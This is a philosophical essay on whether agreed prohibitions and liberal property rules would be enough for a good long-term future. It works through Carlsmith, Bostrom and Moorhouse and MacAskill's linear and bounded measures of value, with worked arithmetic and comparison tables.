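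Carlsmith says much the same about a civilisation of peaceful paperclip-makers who feel no suffering and very little happiness. He thinks a kind man who woke up among them with the power to take over should mostly let them be, even if the man cared far more about fun than about paperclips, and that the man could perhaps leave for another planet.

Carlsmith thinks that being nice to agents with different values means giving some weight to what they want. This includes helping them on their own terms when that requires little sacrifice, so it goes beyond the sample list. Humans living among superintelligences with this attitude would probably keep their homes and might get a good deal of help.

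But respecting boundaries doesn't make the sect's own territory valuable, and that territory could grow. Suppose the sect owns 1% of everything, and its wealth grows by 2% a year relative to everyone else's. After about 464 years it will own 99%, without having robbed or deceived anybody. Forethought sees some hope in this kind of growth, because people who care impartially about future generations tend to save more and might come to own most of the world. But patience helps with any long-term goal, so someone who only wants to make paperclips could get rich this way too.

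Carlsmith doesn't claim that boundaries are natural enough for most agents to converge on them. He thinks even humans haven't settled who owns what, whether wild animals have a right to their territory, or whether a government may tax rich paperclip-makers to help poor staple-makers. Boundaries also aren't absolute. Parents may not torture their children in the privacy of their home, and once an ordinary computer can run a conscious mind, people will have to decide how much privacy to allow in what someone runs on their computer.

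### An economy with nobody to benefit

Competition could produce something emptier than the paperclip sect. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an economy in which digital minds compete for work. Those that spend time on play or friendship lose business to those that don't. Eventually, specialised programs that each perform one task well might replace whole minds. If those programs work just as well without consciousness, nobody conscious may be left. The economy could be far more advanced and intricate than ours, but nobody would benefit from it. Bostrom compares it to a Disneyland without children, and offers it as an extreme possibility.

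This could happen without anyone clearly breaking a rule on the sample list. Conscious people might choose to have no successors, or might edit away their own feelings to keep their jobs. A digital mind that couldn't pay for the computer it ran on would stop running, and agents who all forbid killing might disagree about whether switching it off counts as killing.

*The technology of liberalism* argues, drawing on a talk by Carlsmith, that completely free competition will probably sacrifice some goodness, because the behaviour that is best at gaining power is unlikely to be best in other ways. It also raises the concern that the winners would become strong enough to violate everyone else's boundaries. Agreed prohibitions would prevent that if the winners were motivated to keep them.

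Liberals can reasonably reply that people don't have to compete if their property is secure. A poet who owned a galaxy could write poetry there for a billion years, however unproductive that was, and more efficient rivals could only offer to buy the galaxy. Conscious beings would disappear only if they sold what they had, died without conscious heirs or never owned enough to live on.

This protects the galaxies that such people already own, but nobody owns any yet. If ownership goes to the fastest collector, the collector may well be a machine that feels nothing. People could sensibly agree in advance to reserve a share for conscious beings, but that goes beyond the sample list, and agents that don't care whether anyone is conscious would need some other reason to accept it.

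### Whether self-interest is a good enough guide

Adam Smith observed that the butcher and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, not kindness. Forethought adds that humanity has become vastly richer over a few centuries, though hardly anyone was trying to enrich the whole world. People who pursue their own good might bring about a good future in the same way.

Forethought thinks this is most plausible if the total view, which judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, is true and people learn what is good by experiencing it, as Sinhababu argues they do with pleasure. People looking for the best life would then tend to find the same experiences, and those experiences would fill the world.

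Even so, the best experiences might be open only to minds very unlike ours. A bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat, so a selfish bat would have no reason to create humans. Selfish people might also never create additional happy lives, since they gain nothing from them, and might create miserable digital servants if doing so benefited them. And if wilderness is valuable without being good for anyone, nobody would preserve it out of self-interest.

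Agents might produce some value even when they aim at other things, because nearly every plan requires knowledge and feats of engineering, which may be good in themselves. But people usually produce less of a thing when they want it only for its uses. For example, someone who reads to be well informed will buy fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

The liberal can answer that few people are entirely selfish, and that wealth makes a little altruism go a long way. Suppose a woman spends *x* on herself and *y* on others, and values the result at

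1,000 ln *x* + *y*

The logarithm means that each extra pound she spends on herself benefits her less than the last. Once *x* reaches 1,000, she would rather give the next pound away. With 2,000 pounds she gives away half, and with a million she gives away 99.9%. Someone with the same values who owned a galaxy would give away nearly all of it.

Forethought accepts that very rich people will spend most of their money on the desires that are hardest to satisfy, but doubts that these will be altruistic. Someone might want ever more shrines to himself, or a larger galactic sculpture than his rival's. Billionaires now own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about how people millions of times richer would spend their money, and a liberal could point out that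 6% of a hundred billion galaxies is six billion. Whether that would be enough depends on how one measures the value of a future.

A liberal may also object that replacing the framework with a shared ideal would require somebody to know the right ideal and have the power to impose it. If they were wrong, there might be nowhere left to try anything else. Under the liberal rules, a group that wanted happiness machines could fill its own galaxies with them while other people did something different. This is a strong objection to imposing an ideal, but not to persuading people to adopt one or to caring what sort of agents come to own the galaxies.

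*The technology of liberalism*, which is sympathetic to the view, grants that liberals are like plumbers, who install the pipes and leave the householder to decide what runs through them. The essay borrows another comparison from Carlsmith, that of Johnny Appleseed, who planted apple trees wherever he went because he loved them. The country could have orchards without his neighbours sharing that love. But if every landowner had wanted only widgets, nobody would have planted a tree, even if they had all respected one another's fences.

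## How the measure of value decides whether prohibitions are enough

Suppose agents keep the agreed prohibitions and the liberal's hopes come true. A hundred billion people enjoy the common-sense utopia for as long as the sun allows, and nobody ever uses the other stars. Anna thinks this is almost as good as the future could be, so she thinks prohibitions and ordinary human wishes are almost enough. Ben thinks this future wastes nearly everything, so he thinks they achieve next to nothing. The two may agree on every fact about this future and still disagree about its worth, because they measure value differently.

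### A scale set by gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale on which extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. They place every other future by comparing it with a gamble. If a future *F* for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise, then

*v*(*F*) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Anna might think that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of a best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. The utopia's value for her is then 0.8. Ben might think it is only as good as a gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a best feasible future and otherwise extinction, which makes its value for him 0.0001.

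A different gamble is used to assign values to futures worse than extinction. If certain extinction is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of a terrible one, the terrible future has a value of −1.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if its value is above 0.5, and near-best if it is above 0.9. Anyone who denies that the common-sense utopia is mostly great must think it no better than a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Many people would find that hard to accept, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own view isn't intuitively obvious. They suspect that our intuitions exaggerate how close we are to perfection. A man may think a bigger flat would make his life almost ideal, then move into one and start wanting a garden. But his new wish doesn't prove that he was far from the best life he could have, so the example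 is only a weak reason to distrust Anna.

The scale measures how good a gamble is, but someone may still be wrong to take it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a person could hope for the gamble and also think it very wrong to run such a risk with other people's lives. The scale works only if people can compare any two futures and a best feasible future is better than extinction. Someone who thinks an empty future is no loss can't use it, because 0 and 1 would be the same point.

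Suppose humanity survives, and people who want whatever is best, whatever that turns out to be, have no more influence than they have today. A view is fussy if it implies that a mostly great future is very unlikely under these conditions, with a chance of less than 1%, for example. The more likely such a future is, the more easygoing the view. A fussy view counts only a narrow range of futures as mostly great, but people who know what such a future requires and want to bring it about may still succeed.

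### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future, much as Yudkowsky claims it would. In it, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Similarly, someone with good friends, a good job and severe depression may be much worse off than the average of those three things suggests.

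In their main example there are five independent factors, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The mean of the product is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and 99.9% of them score below about 0.48.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't apply the model to prohibitions, so the following arithmetic is an extension of it. Suppose two of the five factors are freedom from cruelty and freedom from domination, and that agreed prohibitions set both to 1. Only three factors are then left to chance, and the mean rises from 1/32 to 1/8. The chance that the product of *n* factors exceeds *x* is

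1 − *x* × [1 + *L* + *L*²/2! + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!], where *L* = −ln *x*

For *x* = 0.5, this chance rises from about 0.08% with five factors to 3.3% with three. The prohibitions make a good result about 44 times as likely, but nearly 97% of futures still score below 0.5.

The model scores futures slightly lower than the scale does, because even its luckiest futures don't reach 1. The best feasible future, meaning the best in 10,000, scores about 0.64. If a future needs only half that score to count as mostly great, the prohibitions raise the chance of a mostly great future from about 0.6% to 11%.

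Prohibitions are worth more in this model when agents also get their ideals right. If the other three factors are left to chance, setting the first two to 1 raises the mean by 3/32. If shared ideals have already set the other three to 1, it raises the mean from 1/4 to 1, a gain eight times as large. So someone who cares mainly about ideals still has a strong reason to want the prohibitions, since cruelty would spoil even a wise and beautiful civilisation.

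It is generous to suppose that a prohibition can set a factor to 1. A rule against enslavement stops people from owning one another, but it doesn't give anyone an interesting range of choices. If the rules only kept each of the two factors above a half, the mean would be

(3/4)² × (1/2)³ = 9/128 ≈ 0.07

The assumption that the factors are independent is doubtful too, because a society that treats digital minds well may be more likely to think carefully about population and well-being. In the extreme case, all five factors always have the same value. A good future is then fairly likely even without the prohibitions, which raise the mean by half, from 1/6 to 1/4, instead of multiplying it by four.

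The factors are also more likely to go together if agents keep the rules out of moral insight than if they only fear retaliation.

Critics of the model have also objected that it has no negative values, although humanity could spread suffering wildlife through space or mistreat vast numbers of digital minds. We could let one factor range from −1 to 1. The model's mean value would then be 0, and a rule that kept this factor positive would raise the mean to 1/32. But if two factors can be negative, the model gives absurd results, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one. A future that scores −0.5 for cruelty and −0.5 for domination gets +0.25 for the two together. To include bad things properly, we need a measure that counts them separately from good things before combining the two.

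### When value grows with resources

On a *linear* view, the value agents can achieve grows in proportion to the resources they use. Ten galaxies are worth ten times as much as one if agents use them equally well. The total view is roughly linear.

Ben's low opinion of the common-sense utopia makes sense if he holds a linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity's successors could affect about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than the hundred billion Bostrom supposes. On that view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A utopia around one star would achieve far less, since the galaxies contain about 10²² stars.

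Linear views also require agents to use nearly all these resources in almost the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few uses are probably far better than the rest. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. They doubt he meant it literally, but note that his brain was much like everyone else's and that very different minds might feel things no human can. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence, because people may remember or compare such experiences badly.

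Suppose the best use of a star is worth 100 units and using it to support a pleasant human civilisation is worth 1. A universe full of pleasant civilisations would then have 1% of the value of the best possible universe, even if nobody in it ever did anything wrong.

If agents without prohibitions would make one star in a thousand as miserable as the others were pleasant, the value would be

0.999 × 0.01 − 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00998

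Preventing the misery would raise this only to 0.01. Preventing it would matter more if suffering had extra weight. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that people who are uncertain about morality should give bad things about four to ten times as much weight as good ones. With a weight of ten, preventing the misery would raise the value from about 0.0099 to 0.01, and the future would still lack 99% of the value that was possible.

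On a linear view, prohibitions could prevent enormous losses if the alternative were bad enough. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. If agents would otherwise fill half the stars with misery as intense as the best bliss, the value of the future would be close to −0.5. A rule that stopped them would raise it to about zero, but agents would need a positive ideal to raise it much further.

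Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a common-sense utopia. Many people find this fanatical. If the utopia has one star out of 10²² and uses it as well as possible, it has 10⁻²² of the value of a near-best future. The gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵ on the same scale, or roughly a hundred million billion times as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone could accept this comparison and also accept a prohibition on taking such gambles. The prohibition might protect the people in the utopia, but it wouldn't change the judgement that their whole civilisation is worth less than a tiny chance of a near-best future.

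### When value has an upper limit

Anna might avoid fanaticism by holding a *bounded* view, on which the value of a world has an upper limit, however large the world is. Once things are very good, more of the same adds less and less value. This seems to favour the common-sense utopia, but whether it does depends on what the limit applies to.

If Anna's diminishing returns apply to the value of the whole universe, she may end up agreeing with Ben. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can affect, and may contain countless other civilisations. Everything humanity could add would then be a tiny change to an enormous total. A millionaire who finds two £1 coins values the second almost as much as the first, even though money matters less to her the more she has. Similarly, Anna would value each new galaxy about as much as the last, so her view would be linear in practice.

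Anna could instead apply the limit to the difference humanity makes, whatever is happening elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems. For example, they can imply that one gamble is better than another even when the second is at least as likely to bring the universe up to any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. But if Anna accepts this and sets the limit low enough, one good civilisation could achieve a large part of what she cares about.

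She must then decide how to combine good and bad things. Under *separate aggregation*, she adds up the goods and applies the limit to them, does the same for the bads, and then subtracts. Under *joint aggregation*, she first subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the limit to what remains. A simple function with a limit of 1 is

*f*(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 1)

With separate aggregation, the value of *g* units of good and *b* units of bad is *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*). With joint aggregation, it is *f*(*g* − *b*), as long as *g* is greater than *b*.

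Suppose Anna can have either 10 units of good with 1 of bad, or 5 units of good with no bad, a choice that Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss. Under separate aggregation, the first option is worth 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second 0.83, so she should choose the second. Under joint aggregation, the first option is worth *f*(9) = 0.90, which is more than 0.83, so she should choose the first.

The difference becomes extreme for a large civilisation. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star counts as one unit, which this function places halfway to the limit of 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation that spreads to all 10²² stars and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. The goods bring its value almost to 1, but the bads amount to one star's worth and subtract about a half. The total is just under a half, so the future narrowly fails to be mostly great.

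Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that bounded views with separate aggregation are fussy, since hardly any likely future would be as free of bad things as these views require. But agents who agreed never to cause suffering would make such a future much more likely. The table compares four futures using the function above, and assumes that the best use of a star is 100 times as good as a common-sense utopia. These values are invented to illustrate the three measures.

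| Future | Linear | Bounded, separate | Bounded, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopias around every star but ten, which are full of misery | 0.01 | 0.09 | Almost 1 |
| Utopias around every star | 0.01 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Utopias around nine stars, silent factories around the rest | About 10⁻²³ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Silent factories around every star | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Prohibitions help most in the separate column, where removing ten miserable stars raises the value from 0.09 to almost 1. Agents would also need very little agreement on ideals. Nine people who each owned a star and wanted a utopia there could bring the future to the threshold of near-best, even if widget-maximisers owned all the other stars. Moral trade could easily secure nine stars for people who wanted them. Some people would still have to want utopias, because a future with only silent factories is worth nothing on any of the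 three measures.

### How much suffering a rule would have to exclude

The sample list might not exclude enough bad things to satisfy a view this sensitive to them. It forbids gratuitous suffering, but people in a free civilisation would still fall ill, lose friends and hurt one another emotionally. Suppose each person has one very bad hour in a hundred years, or about one hour in 876,000, and that hour is as bad as an ordinary hour is good. Across 10²² stars, this adds up to more than 10¹⁶ stars' worth of bad things, and on this view the future's value falls almost to zero even though nobody has broken a rule. Agents would also need an ideal of preventing harm, and would have to be extraordinarily good at acting on it.

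They could also stay small. With the same bad hour in every life, a civilisation around 1,000 stars would have a value of about 0.998, while one around a million stars would have less than 0.5, although its people would be just as happy. This is a reason to doubt the view, since it implies that settling the hundredth star makes the future better and settling the millionth makes it worse, even though both are equally pleasant.

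Many people think there is no limit to how bad things can get, since any horror could be twice as large. If Anna agrees, she should subtract the full amount of bad things, and a single star's worth of them would cancel all the good in the universe. Ten stars' worth would make the future much worse than extinction. This strengthens the case for prohibitions, but it also makes humanity's survival risky, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

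If bad things can count only up to a limit, more suffering would hardly matter in a world with so much suffering that it was already close to that limit. An agent with this view might add a vast amount of torment to create a little happiness, and might not regard the torment as gratuitous. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think that the least implausible bounded views count goods and bads separately and put no meaningful limit on the bads.

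Joint aggregation is more easygoing, but it can make prohibitions seem almost pointless. If 60% of the stars had utopias and 40% had equally intense misery, the goods would exceed the bads by 2 × 10²¹ stars' worth, so the future's value would be almost 1. Sparing everyone on the miserable stars would hardly raise it. Anyone who finds this appalling has a reason either to reject the measure or to think that the wrong of causing misery doesn't depend on how much it lowers the future's value.

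Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a related objection. They describe a future in which millions of galaxies of good things exactly balance millions of galaxies of bad ones, so that it is no better than extinction. With joint aggregation, adding a utopia around one star would make this future mostly great. They find it strange that such a small change could matter so much.

A view first proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng avoids this sudden jump. It multiplies people's average well-being by a number that grows with the population, but more and more slowly. One extra utopia hardly changes the average, so it hardly changes the result. Prohibitions also achieve more on this view. If 60% of people have a well-being of +1 and 40% have −1, the average is 0.2. If agents never create the miserable people, the average is 1 and the future is about five times as good. One problem with the view is that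 adding people with good lives can make the world worse if everyone else's life is even better.

### When nobody is sure which measure is right

People who can't decide between these measures might try to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal probability to an unbounded view, a view with both an upper and a lower limit, and a view with only an upper limit. They suppose that the common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on each of the others. Its average value is

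(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.53

On this calculation, prohibitions could be enough for a mostly great future, if free people then created the utopia themselves.

The calculation assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is implausible. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, this meant that the best feasible future was vastly better than it had seemed. If we still assign that future a value of 1, the value of anything of a fixed size falls to less than a billionth of what it was, and the unbounded view loses nearly all its influence on ordinary choices. But learning that more is at stake on a view seems a poor reason to ignore it.

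They consider other ways to compare the views, and the most plausible ones give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures. Anna would then have to give Ben's opinion more weight than a simple average would, and agreement on prohibitions would secure a smaller part of what is at stake.

Agreed prohibitions could also change which risks are worth taking. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one:

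| Plan | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

With the simple average, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction, because one of the three views assigns the worst feasible future a value of −10,000, which outweighs everything else. Suppose agreed prohibitions ruled out the dystopia and extinction took its place. If a near-best future is worth 1, the ambitious plan would then be worth 0.7 and the cautious one about 0.53. So better protection against terrible futures strengthens the case for trying to achieve an excellent one, which requires a view about what would make a future excellent.

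### How much a surviving future might achieve

Forethought reports that in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, after considering that people might come to agree on what is good or trade with those who cared about it. After more analysis he settled on 5–10%. This is his personal judgement, not a calculation from a model.

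The estimate is higher than one might expect given how fussy most views are, because people may deliberately aim at a good future. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers wanted to build them.

Surviving futures could achieve an average of 5–10% of their potential in very different ways. All of them might achieve about 7%, or 7% of them might be superb and the rest nearly worthless. In the second case, a good outcome would depend mostly on whether anyone with influence had the right ideals, and prohibitions would help mainly by protecting those people and letting them trade.

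MacAskill uses similar numbers to compare surviving with flourishing. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and a surviving future is worth 0.1 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Keeping the chance of survival at 80% but making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. A rule against killing would mostly help with survival, so on these numbers the larger gain would have to come from something other than that rule.

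Such fractions can mislead, as Moorhouse warned, because a future that falls far short of the best feasible one may still be wonderful. MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that introduced the series, makes a similar point with Cockaigne, an imaginary medieval land where people never grew old and could eat as much as they liked. A medieval peasant would probably think that people in rich countries today live in Cockaigne. These countries are still far from perfect societies, but a peasant who moved to one would be right to think that her life had improved enormously.

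A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* objects that survival might be bad in itself. Most wild animals may have miserable lives, and people might create digital minds that suffer while they work. If so, the average future could be worse than extinction. MacAskill agrees that this possibility matters, but he expects wild animals to be a tiny part of the future population. The sun emits about two billion times the energy that reaches the Earth, so digital minds powered by that energy could outnumber animals by more than a billion to one.

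If he is right about the numbers, most future suffering would be suffering that somebody chose to allow when designing or running a mind. A prohibition on causing gratuitous suffering would then cover a much larger share of future suffering than it covers of the suffering in nature today, provided that agents recognised which digital minds could suffer.
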